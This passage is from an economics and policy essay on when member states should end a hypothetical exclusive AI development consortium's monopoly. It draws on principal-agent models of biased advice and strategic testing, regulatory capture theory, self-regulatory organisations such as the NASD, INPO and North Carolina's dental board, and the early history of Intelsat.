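With a bias of two years, the latest date is year 18, and with a bias of four, it is year 16. At five years or more, the states should ignore the consortium and open in year 15. The same reasoning gives an earliest date to guard against early bias. An earliest date *E* matters only when the neutral date lies between 10 and *E* + *k*, and setting *E* equal to the average of the neutral dates in that range gives *E* = 10 + *k*. In both cases, the states should give the consortium less freedom when they can trust it less.

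A more elaborate rule would not improve on a single limit. The consortium would pick whichever allowed date was closest to its own preference, so the states can gain only by ruling out the dates at one extreme.

In the full model, these limits are values of *X*. If *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between *θ*₀ and 1, the latest date comes when *X* reaches (*β*/(*β* − 1)) × (*I* + *b*)/*θ*₀, and the earliest when it reaches (*β*/(*β* − 1)) × (*I* + *b*). Suppose *θ*₀ is 0.2 and *X* is 250 at the consortium's founding. With the biases used above, the latest date is 8.0 years after founding, at *X* = 1,250, and the earliest is 4.8 years after founding, at *X* = 650. The table gives the number of years from founding to opening.

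| Readiness (*θ*) | Neutral date | Late bias, no limit | Late bias, latest date | Early bias, no limit | Early bias, earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

Both limits are right on average but wrong in particular cases, and the latest date's errors are more dangerous. When outsiders are fully ready, the earliest date delays opening by 1.3 years, and some benefits are lost. When outsiders are least ready, the latest date forces the states to open 3.5 years too soon, despite the consortium's correct warning that opening is unsafe.

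This recommendation is possible because the model's worst case is mild. At *θ* = 0.2 and *X* = 1,250, opening brings a gain of 250 for a cost of 100. A catastrophe would mean a negative *θ*, which the model excludes. Even within the model, the latest date depends heavily on the worst case. Halving *θ*₀ to 0.1 delays it by another 3.5 years, and the delay grows without limit as *θ*₀ approaches zero. States that saw a real chance that opening would be worthless or harmful could not use this model to justify a latest date.

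An earliest date also requires more self-discipline from the states than a latest date does. The states will keep to the latest date without having to promise anything, because by the time *X* reaches 1,250 they can infer from the consortium's long silence that *θ* is no higher than 0.6, and waiting for more advice is no longer worthwhile. An earliest date works only if the states keep the decision until then and, in effect, give it away afterwards by promising to accept the consortium's advice. When *θ* is 0.5, the consortium recommends opening after 5.1 years, but the states can tell that they ought to wait until 6.9. If the consortium expects them to break their promise and wait, it will start to exaggerate again.

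A real group of member states might find it harder to enforce a latest date than a single principal, which ends the monopoly when it loses patience. Under a two-thirds voting rule, a minority that profits from the monopoly could block the decision, so the treaty would have to set a latest date from the start.

States could also reduce the delay by finding out more for themselves. Grenadier and colleagues add a constant chance that the principal learns *θ* without the agent's help. This helps the states directly when they do learn it, and it also leads a late-biased agent to recommend action sooner, because the states may find out the truth before the agent gains much from stalling. An outside inspector who might discover that the consortium was withholding good news could therefore speed up the certificate, even if the inspection found nothing.

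### When the consortium controls the tests

So far we have assumed that the consortium knows how ready outsiders are. In practice it might not know until it ran the right tests, and it could put them off if it wanted to delay. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, model an agent who can design any test at any time. Neither side knows *θ* at first, both see every result, and the agent cannot fake a result or make a binding promise about future tests.

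To use the earlier numbers, suppose outsiders are either fully ready (*θ* = 1) or not ready at all (*θ* = 0). Without further evidence, the states would open when *X* times the probability that outsiders are ready reached 500. If they put that probability at 84%, they would open when *X* reached 595.

Suppose the consortium has a strong late bias, with *b* = −200. It does nothing until the states are about to open and then runs a weak test. The test has a 20% chance of proving outsiders ready, in which case the states open. Otherwise the states' confidence slips to 80%, just low enough that they wait about three more months, until *X* reaches 625. The consortium then runs another weak test. Orlov and colleagues call this drop-by-drop release of evidence "pipetting". A thorough test at the start would have had an 84% chance of proving outsiders ready.

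Every result in this sequence is genuine and public, yet on average the states do no better than if the consortium had run no tests. After a positive result they open, as they were about to do anyway, and after a negative one they are exactly indifferent between opening and waiting. Opening, which they would have chosen without the tests, is therefore never worse than waiting.

Pipetting stops when the states are doubtful enough to prefer waiting for a conclusive test. With these numbers, that happens at about 62% confidence. The consortium runs the conclusive test at *X* = 1,500, when it would itself like to open. With the smaller bias of −50, the states would wait for a conclusive test at any confidence up to about 92%. The consortium would then run no tests until *X* reached 750, when it would reveal everything at once. The result would be late but useful, much as in Grenadier and colleagues'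 model.

Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drug companies that want to keep a product on sale while the FDA considers a recall. The model predicts that a company will first run noisy trials that are unlikely to find harm, and will run an informative trial and withdraw the drug voluntarily only if bad news builds up. They offer some anecdotal support for this and suggest that regulators treat a long run of inconclusive tests as a sign of possible trouble. A consortium that published a small, ambiguous study shortly before every vote on exclusivity would fit this pattern, but so might honest researchers who were working on a hard problem and preparing for a meeting.

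Whether a fixed timetable for testing would help the states would depend largely on who wrote it. In the model, a strongly biased agent would like to commit to one thorough test at a later date, because that promise would persuade the principal to wait. Orlov and colleagues think this may be one reason why drug companies hire outside firms to run trials, and they expect such trials to be more informative but also much later. If the states are already confident enough that the consortium would otherwise release information to them a little at a time, it can choose a date for the promised test that leaves them no better off than with no tests at all.

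The value of such promises depends on the setting. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) shows that in a broad class of models, the party controlling the information can do just as well without the ability to make promises, by releasing the information in the right order. The paper's results do not cover the case that produces pipetting, where public conditions change unpredictably and the agent cannot commit itself.

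### Why the two models disagree about early bias

If the consortium wants to open early, Orlov and colleagues predict that it will run a full test immediately and disclose everything. The states know that a consortium in a hurry will be tempted to release more evidence soon, so after a partial test they wait for the rest. The consortium can speed up the decision only by settling the question. It may even end up worse off than if it had no tests to offer, since the states might then have opened on the evidence they already had. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) similarly finds that a sender who loses from delay, and who controls both how informative the evidence is and when to stop providing it, loses nothing by being fully transparent.

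In Grenadier and colleagues' model, by contrast, an early-biased agent never reveals everything. The results differ because the models involve different kinds of information. A consortium that wants outsiders to be ready can say they are whether or not it is true, so the states discount its advice. They do not need to discount a test result that the consortium could not have faked.

Early bias would therefore do much less harm if governments could check the evidence themselves, but with a strong late bias, checking may not help at all. States that receive only advice will ignore it and pick their own date, and states that receive tests a little at a time are on average no better off than if they had none. Evidence about AI safety would probably fall between the two models. A government might be able to rerun a test of a particular AI model, but it would have to take the consortium's word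 for whether passing meant that outsiders could safely build the next one.

Full disclosure also depends on the assumption that the consortium must reveal every result it obtains. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) drops that assumption. Its sender runs tests in private and chooses which results to show the receiver. In one example, the receiver is a buyer who wants to be 75% sure that a product is good before buying it, and the product has an even chance of being good. The sender repeats one test as often as possible and shows a favourable result if there is one. The buyer knows this and demands stronger evidence from any single test, but still buys in two thirds of cases, exactly as often as if the sender had openly designed one test and had to publish the result.

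If the states faced the same odds as Arieli and Stewart's buyer and demanded the same certainty, an early-biased consortium could get them to open in two thirds of cases, although outsiders were ready in only half. One opening in four would be a mistake. But the buyer decides only once and cannot wait for more evidence. States that could wait would be harder to persuade, because the ability to wait forces full disclosure in Orlov and colleagues' model.

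### Unknown bias, several agents and payments

Both models assume that the principal knows which way the agent leans and by how much. The member states probably would not know this about the consortium. It would have motives to decide late and motives to decide early, and the balance could change with a new director general.

The same advice can then call for opposite responses. Suppose the consortium follows its own preference and recommends opening when *X* is 875. If its bias is −50, *θ* is about 0.86 and the neutral date passed two years ago, so the states should open immediately. If its bias is +30, *θ* is 0.4 and the neutral date is still 1.8 years away, so they should wait. Setting both an earliest and a latest date would not fully protect the states. In the table's worst case, an early-biased consortium would like to open after 9.7 years, which is already too soon, and a latest date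 of 8.0 years would force it to open even sooner.

The assumption of a single agent is also doubtful, since evaluators, managers and contractors would have different prospects after the monopoly ended. The states may be better off with several agents than with one. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that a decision-maker gains from consulting two experts with opposite biases, but not from adding a second expert biased in the same direction. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a variant of MAGIC with a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction. If all of them depended on exclusivity for their funding, they would be biased in the same direction, and their agreement would add little. It would be more useful for the states to consult both a consortium that wanted to delay and a company that wanted to enter the market.

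Neither main model gives payments a central role. One remedy would be to pay a late-biased consortium when it opened, or an early-biased one for each year it waited. Grenadier and colleagues tried simple schemes of this kind and found that even the best never fully removes the disagreement. In Orlov and colleagues' model, a principal who could pay the agent a bonus for acting would choose not to.

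More flexible contracts can do better. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, considers an expert who knows how much work a project needs and wants to prolong it. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches, so the expert earns more by finishing early. If the employer can also learn from the project's output, the deadline is firm at first and softens if the project performs badly. Such a deadline would suit an AI consortium better than a fixed date, provided the consortium could not produce the bad results itself.

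Another limitation of Grenadier and colleagues' model is that the agent knows everything from the start. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) models a breakthrough that happens at an unpredictable time and that only the agent sees. The agent would be better off if nobody acted on it, like a manager who hides how good a subordinate has become for fear of losing them. In the simplest case, the best scheme treats the agent well until a deadline, and worse afterwards if the agent hasn't disclosed a breakthrough. In more general cases, the treatment worsens gradually. Unemployment insurance in Germany and France follows the first pattern, with a generous benefit until a set date and a low one afterwards, while Italy tapers the benefit.

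For a consortium, this might mean a full budget for a fixed number of years, then a smaller one until it issued the certificate. Exclusivity could continue past the deadline, so the states would not have to end the monopoly while doing so was still unsafe. But Curello and Sinander assume that the agent can disclose a breakthrough only if it has happened. A consortium facing a budget cut might certify that outsiders were ready when they were not.

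## Capture and the record of self-regulatory organizations

Companies outside the consortium would also have a stake in the end certificate, and they could pressure anyone involved in the decision. Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when such pressure steers a public decision toward the interests of a regulated or favoured group. The theory grew out of studies of American railways, trucking and airlines. Much of it concerns rules that keep competitors out, and the consortium's exclusivity would be an extreme example.

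### Small groups with a lot to gain

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would prefer protection from competitors to cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. Oil import quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

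Voters tolerate such policies because they vote rarely and on all issues at once, and because a rule that costs each of them a few dollars a year is hardly worth studying. The firms that gain millions from the rule study it closely, and they can offer a political party money and votes. A politician who denied ten industries their privileges would face ten well-funded campaigns to elect someone who would grant them, and few voters would notice the savings.

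Suppose an AI monopoly raised its prices so that five billion users paid an extra $100 billion a year in total, or $20 each. If five contractors shared a fifth of that money equally, each would gain $4 billion a year, enough to fund a lot of lobbying.

Stigler's evidence was uneven. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also compared the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back road freight. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railways carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. A similar attempt to explain when states began licensing eleven occupations did much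 worse, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Veterinarians obtained licensing later in states with more livestock, where their customers were farmers with a shared interest in low fees. Organised opponents can evidently delay a restriction. An AI consortium would have such opponents from the start, since the excluded companies would be few, rich and angry. Its politics might resemble a fight between two industries more than the licensing of barbers.

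That opposition might weaken over time. A company that could not lawfully build frontier AI for ten years would move into another business or close, and some companies that would have lobbied against the ban would never be founded. The consortium could also divide its opponents. An excluded company wants to be let in, but might not care whether its rivals are. If the consortium offered it a contract or approved a training run for it, it might start to support the ban.

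Stigler's theory didn't explain why industries don't get everything they want. Sam Peltzman, the critic of drug regulation mentioned earlier, offered an explanation in 1976. A politician who raises a regulated price gains support from the industry as its profits rise and loses support from customers. Each increase adds less profit than the one before, until a small increase adds nothing at the price a monopolist would choose. The last step up to that price would lose the politician more support than it gained, so the politician stops below it.

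If a product costs $20 to make and sells 100 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, competition would bring the price down to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. A politician who cares twice as much about a dollar of the industry's profit as about a dollar of the customers' losses would choose a price of about $47, and one who cares five times as much would choose about $56.

The length of a monopoly can be a compromise in the same way. If each extra year angered the public more than the last, a captured certifier would end exclusivity later than a neutral one would, but earlier than the contractors wanted. However, Peltzman's reasoning depends on customers noticing what they are losing. With only one lawful developer, nobody could see what competitors would have charged or invented.

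Peltzman has since pointed out that rules which do some good can also protect large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The FDA's required tests for new drugs are expensive, and a big company can afford them more easily than a small innovator. Small American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010 for a similar reason. A consortium's safety conditions for new developers could be entirely justified and still leave only two or three companies able to meet them.

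### Evidence that somebody wants to hide

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, final version 1991) dropped Stigler and Peltzman's implicit assumption that politicians know what their regulators know. Its model has a firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm's costs are either low or high, and the firm knows which. If Congress doesn't know, it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept, so a low-cost firm makes an extra profit. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found none.

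A low-cost firm would therefore pay the agency to keep quiet. Outright bribes are rare because they are illegal, so the firm may have to use jobs, favours or friendly treatment, which are worth less to officials than they cost to provide. If *R* is the extra profit at stake and the firm spends 1 + *λ* dollars to give officials a dollar's worth of benefit, it can offer them at most *R*/(1 + *λ*) in benefits. If *R* is $10 million and *λ* is 1, Congress has to reward the agency with $5 million for producing the proof. In the model, Congress both rewards the agency and reduces *R*, accepting a less efficient firm so that there is less profit to hide.

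In this model, a group's power depends on what it wants as well as what it can pay. Customers want the firm to produce a lot, which happens when Congress knows the truth, so they have nothing to gain from buying the agency's silence. Residents who suffer from the firm's pollution do gain if the agency hides proof that costs are high, because Congress then orders less output and the air is cleaner. The firm also gains from an uninformed Congress in some circumstances. Laffont and Tirole find that the two groups' pressures add up instead of cancelling out, even though the groups seem to be natural opponents.

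The same reasoning shows who could gain by influencing a consortium's evaluators. Suppose exclusivity continues until somebody proves that outsiders are ready. Contractors who profit from the monopoly would then have a reason to pay evaluators to hide such proof. The excluded companies would have no reason to pay them to hide proof that outsiders are not ready, because the ban continues with or without it. But once the evidence looks good enough for certification, those companies would want evaluators to hide any newly found flaw. If a treaty instead ended exclusivity unless somebody proved a danger, they would have that motive from the beginning.

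In the previous section's models, the consortium had a fixed bias of its own. Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that an unbiased evaluator could become biased on discovering evidence that is valuable to somebody else. A check of evaluators' finances when they took the job would miss this bias.

### What it takes to prove capture

People often allege capture on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give an example that scholars have repeated for decades. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to take the railways' view as it grew older. His letter is evidence of what one interested party expected, but not of what the commission later did.

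Carpenter and Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, a critic has to do the following:

- state what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to show that the statement is wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry
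- show that the industry meant to cause the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

That some industry benefited is not enough. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will nearly always find one.

For an AI consortium, the neutral date, which is a range rather than a single day, could serve as the statement of the public interest. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the purposes written into a statute are one possible measure of the public interest. The equivalent of those purposes would be the treaty's conditions for ending exclusivity. If the conditions were vague, a contractor could argue that no delay had violated them, and a critic would have trouble proving otherwise.

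A consortium that delayed to protect its own budget, without encouragement from a company, would not be captured under this definition, although the public would suffer the same delay. Laws against lobbying and bribery might not prevent it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is common and think critics abandon useful rules too readily. For a consortium, proof of some industry influence would therefore not by itself justify ending exclusivity. If outsiders were still likely to build something catastrophic, a captured monopoly might be better than an open race.

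### Developers' influence on AI law

AI developers already influence how laws about them are written. In June 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat it that way. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill requiring developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsor accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for, including the removal of a proposed new regulator. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

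In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This reply is consistent with either careless drafting or a retreat under criticism.

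None of these episodes meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The companies' actions are clear in each case, but the Anthropic bill was only a proposal, so policy had not changed. People who accept that AI is dangerous also still disagree about how easily a government should be able to block a model. And companies can suggest changes that improve a law, because they know things about their systems that legislators don't.

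Developers do not always win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by Transformer, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, while groups favouring AI safety did well. The public may be less silent about AI than Stigler's theory would predict. But an election campaign is short, whereas settling the wording of an end certificate's conditions could take years of technical meetings, and contractors would send staff to all of them.

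### When members regulate themselves

To capture a government regulator, an industry has to win over outside officials. In a self-regulatory organization, members of the trade set and enforce the rules themselves, often with legal force. An exclusive consortium that set safety standards for its own laboratories and contractors would be in a similar position.

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, asked how strictly a self-regulatory organization would police fraud if it cared only about its members' welfare. They found that it would investigate less often than customers would choose, and that lax enforcement can give members who otherwise compete much of the market power of a monopoly.

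*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives a numerical version of the model. A client invests through a broker. The investment pays 200 one time in four and 20 otherwise, but only the broker sees the result. A broker who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180. To discourage this, the client can rely on investigations and fines or pay the broker a bonus for reporting a good result.

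Suppose, to simplify, that a dishonest broker loses the whole 180 if caught, and that brokers care only about their average income. If the association never investigates, the client has to offer a bonus of 180 to make honesty worthwhile, and gains nothing extra from a good investment. If the association investigates 30% of the poor results that brokers report, a liar keeps the 180 only 70% of the time, so a bonus of 126 is enough. Members therefore earn more from each client when the association investigates less, but if it investigates too little, clients take their money elsewhere. Under these assumptions, a rate of 30% is best for the members. Van Koten and Ortmann, who assume that brokers dislike risk, put it at 32%.

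A government acting for the clients would investigate 67% of the time, even though each investigation costs it four times as much as it costs the association. In the model, the government acts second, after seeing how often the association investigates. If the association investigates 32% of the time, the government adds investigations of its own. The clients bear the cost, some of them leave, and the members' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the association investigates 67% of the time, the government adds none and the members get 11. The threat of government investigations is therefore enough to make strictness the better choice for the members, and it raises the clients' payoff from 7 to 13.

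Van Koten and Ortmann tested this in a Prague laboratory with 168 participants, who played the association or the government for money over ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choice. Participants playing the government nearly always responded well, but those playing the association often failed to foresee the response.

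The participants could see the payoffs and knew that the government could see the association's policy and would act on it. Member states would rarely be in that government's position, because they would depend on the consortium for evidence and some would profit from exclusivity. If the consortium did not believe that they would act, the threat of action would not make it stricter.

Self-regulation can also displace other kinds of discipline. In DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, clients can punish a broker with a poor record by leaving. An association that investigates its own members can weaken this penalty and make clients worse off. An AI consortium's customers could not threaten to leave in any case, because there would be no other lawful supplier.

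### Leniency toward members

Self-regulators can fail by being too lenient with their members or too hard on outsiders. Leniency would mainly affect how carefully a consortium tested its own systems. It would affect the timing of the end certificate less directly, but could lead the consortium to issue it earlier if the companies waiting to build were its own contractors.

Some of the best-documented cases of leniency involve American stockbrokers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) regulated its members and owned the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them traded. Dealers then quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as three eighths, in 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they examined. The gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore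 at least a quarter of a dollar, and the dealers kept it. Shortly after newspapers reported the study, dealers in several of the largest stocks began to use odd eighths.

Using public data, two academics found a pattern that the dealers' own regulator, the NASD, had not stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and reported in 1996 that the NASD had neglected its duty to police the market. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years, and dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

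At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), "specialist" firms matched buyers with sellers and were supposed to put customers' orders ahead of their own. In 2004 five of these firms agreed to pay more than $240 million over charges that they had traded ahead of customers. The SEC found the following year that the exchange had failed to police them. The exchange's chairman, Richard Grasso, had resigned in 2003 over a pay package of about $140 million. The committee that approved it had included executives of companies the exchange regulated. When an organization's members set its leader's pay, the leader has a reason to please them. This does not show that the executives were buying leniency, and Grasso later won the right to keep the money. Pay can also bias individual inspectors, as experiments with auditors have shown.

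Scandals are a poor guide to the average self-regulator, because people rarely investigate the ones that work. Andrew King and Michael Lenox avoided this problem in a 2000 study of the American chemical industry. The industry's main trade association had created a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to adopt codes of conduct on pollution and safety, but the association did not punish those that broke them. King and Lenox compared emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and type of production. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies did.

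Companies with worse records were more likely to join, perhaps because they most needed the good name. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and found that the programme raised members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In a related study, they found that it reduced accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. That may be why the same unenforced codes reduced accidents but not pollution.

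Self-regulation has been most successful in nuclear power, where companies had even more reason to worry about one another's accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their reactors. INPO sends experienced operators to each plant about every two years and gives it a grade. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them in front of the companies' chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how effective the embarrassment of a poor grade was.

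INPO could also put pressure on a company that ignored it. In 1987, government regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. INPO severely criticised the company's management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Companies also depended on a shared insurer that took INPO's grades into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a reactor if INPO failed to get results. The NRC's power resembles the threat in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

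American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC also tightened its rules, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling reactors to companies in competitive electricity markets improved their operating performance by about 10%. INPO and the NRC also both failed to prevent severe corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, despite inspecting the plant for years. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid until only a thin steel lining remained.

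Three Mile Island convinced nuclear companies that one more accident might close every reactor in the country. Most of them were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. Laboratories inside an AI consortium might have similar reasons to supervise one another closely. But INPO had no power to ban new reactor operators, so we can't tell from its success how it would have used such a power. Fear of another accident might have led it to keep out newcomers as firmly as it corrected its members.

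### Keeping outsiders out

The clearest record of a self-regulator excluding outsiders concerns teeth whitening. *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners* (Rosch, 2011), written for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, sets out the facts. The board was a state agency that licensed dentists. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and the state's other dentists elected them. Many members earned money by whitening teeth in their own practices.

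Around 2003, people without dental licences began to offer teeth whitening in North Carolina's shopping malls, salons and spas. They typically charged $100 to $150 a session, according to the FTC, while dentists usually charged at least $300. Many of the dentists' complaints to the state dental board mentioned the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

The board had no authority to order the newcomers to stop, but it could have asked a court to do so or referred them to a prosecutor. Instead, from 2006, it sent at least 47 letters to 29 providers and manufacturers, many headed as orders or notices to "cease and desist". In 2007 it began sending such letters without investigating first. It also sent eleven letters asking mall operators not to rent space to non-dentists. The board's dentists handled the cases without its consumer member and dental hygienist, who were entitled to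 take part. The letters led many providers to stop, partly because some thought the letters had the force of law, and led some malls to cancel leases.

The FTC ruled that North Carolina's dental board had illegally excluded competitors, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) agreed that antitrust law applied. States can normally restrict competition without breaking that law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, Kennedy (2015) wrote for six of the nine justices that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates has this protection only if the state actively supervises it. The three dissenters thought the board was protected because it was a state agency.

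This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the letters and meeting records show what the dentists did and what they wanted. The public interest is the least certain part, since the small number of reported harms does not prove that whitening in a mall was safe, and the board could cite a state law that defined removing stains from teeth as dentistry.

The dentists exceeded their powers, but a consortium might not need to. MAGIC's power to lower its computing limit has a good safety purpose, but the consortium could also use it to outlaw a competitor. No international antitrust agency exists that could take the consortium to court.

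Boards like North Carolina's are common. The legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth counted 1,790 occupational licensing boards in the United States in 2017 and found that the law required 85% of them to have a majority of members from the licensed profession. She later spent several years attending board meetings in Tennessee, and her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) describes boards that pursued unlicensed competitors energetically but often gave dangerous members of their own profession another chance. An AI consortium that required outsiders to pass tests its own laboratories had failed would raise the same suspicion of favoring its members.

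A board controlled by its members can exclude people, but that does not show how often boards do so. In 1974, Alex Maurizi looked for evidence of exclusion by comparing pass rates in licensing examinations with the number of applicants. In many occupations, boards passed a smaller share when more people applied, as one would expect if they were protecting their members' incomes. But a surge of applicants might also include a larger share of unprepared people, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The equivalent in a consortium would be a readiness standard that rose whenever outsiders came close to meeting it, though new discoveries about AI risk could also cause that.

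The SEC's 1996 report on the NASD also describes exclusion. Some small firms used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The dealers lost money on these trades and wanted the NASD to restrain the firms. The SEC found that the NASD had enforced its rules against the firms with unusual zeal, and had imposed conditions on some membership applicants that were not in its rules. International organizations can have similar motives. Intelsat, for example, lobbied governments against rival satellites.

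These cases are better evidence of late bias than the leniency cases, but they all concern bodies that decided about individual competitors while keeping their own legal powers. None of these bodies had to certify that the whole system of restriction should end. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a government agency rather than a self-regulatory organization, came closer to that situation. For decades it protected the established airlines from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss think it may be the American case nearest to proven capture, though they doubt that even this capture was complete.

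In 1977 President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to lead the board. Kahn had long studied regulation and thought airlines should compete. Under his leadership, the board approved new routes and discount fares much more freely, and he supported the 1978 law that removed its powers in stages. Most of the large airlines opposed the law at first. The board closed at the end of 1984. Kahn had left for another job in the White House after the law passed, and he could also return to his university, so he lost little when the board closed.

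Kahn also had evidence from airlines that flew within a single state, over which the board had no authority. Anyone could see that by the mid-1970s such airlines in California and Texas were charging roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for flights of similar length. The director of an exclusive AI consortium would lack such evidence because the consortium would have no lawful competitors.

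## Intelsat, an international monopoly that judged its own rivals

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for an exclusive AI consortium than the Civil Aeronautics Board, a national agency that Congress could abolish by passing a law. Intelsat was an international body, a treaty gave it some protection from competition, and its own governing bodies judged whether a new competitor would do it too much harm. In 1983 its management and largest owner fought to keep competitors out, but by 1999 both wanted to turn Intelsat into an ordinary company. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concentrates on Intelsat's early years, but the later years are more relevant to how a monopoly ends.

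### How the monopoly began

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, though the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Intelsat followed in 1964, and Comsat managed it until 1979. Each member government chose an organisation to own its share, usually the national telephone monopoly. The owners paid for the satellites roughly in proportion to their use and earned a return on their investment. In 1990, according to the Cato Institute, Comsat owned about a quarter of Intelsat, the British owner held 13%, and no other owner held more than 10%.

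A single system made technical sense at first. *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) explains that it might have needed 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, and that many countries would have had to share the cost and coordinate their ground stations. In 1965, however, Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, worked well from a high orbit where it seemed to hang over one spot on the equator. Three such satellites could cover the world. The United States kept arguing for a single system on the grounds that it would be efficient and would help poor countries.

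The founding agreements were temporary, and from 1969 to 1971 the members negotiated permanent ones. The United States wanted members to promise not to use any other satellites for international public services. France led a group that wanted to allow regional systems. These countries feared for their independence in communications and thought Intelsat was awarding too few contracts to companies outside the United States. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, contained a compromise in Article XIV(d).

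### The economic-harm test

Under Article XIV(d), a member that wanted to use another satellite system for international public telecommunications first had to consult Intelsat. The consultation was meant to prevent technical interference and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and to protect direct links between members through its satellites.

The member proposing the system had to show that it would do no such harm. Intelsat's director general analysed the proposal and reported to the Board of Governors, where each member's votes depended on its investment. The board then advised the Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The assembly had to give its findings within six months.

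These findings were only recommendations. Intelsat maintained that a member had to consider them in good faith and explain any decision to ignore them. Disputes could go to binding arbitration, and in an extreme case the assembly could expel a member. Schwartz thought the assembly was unlikely to expel the United States, since that would have wrecked Intelsat. Intelsat produced and reviewed the evidence about its competitors, but each government kept the final decision about its own satellites.

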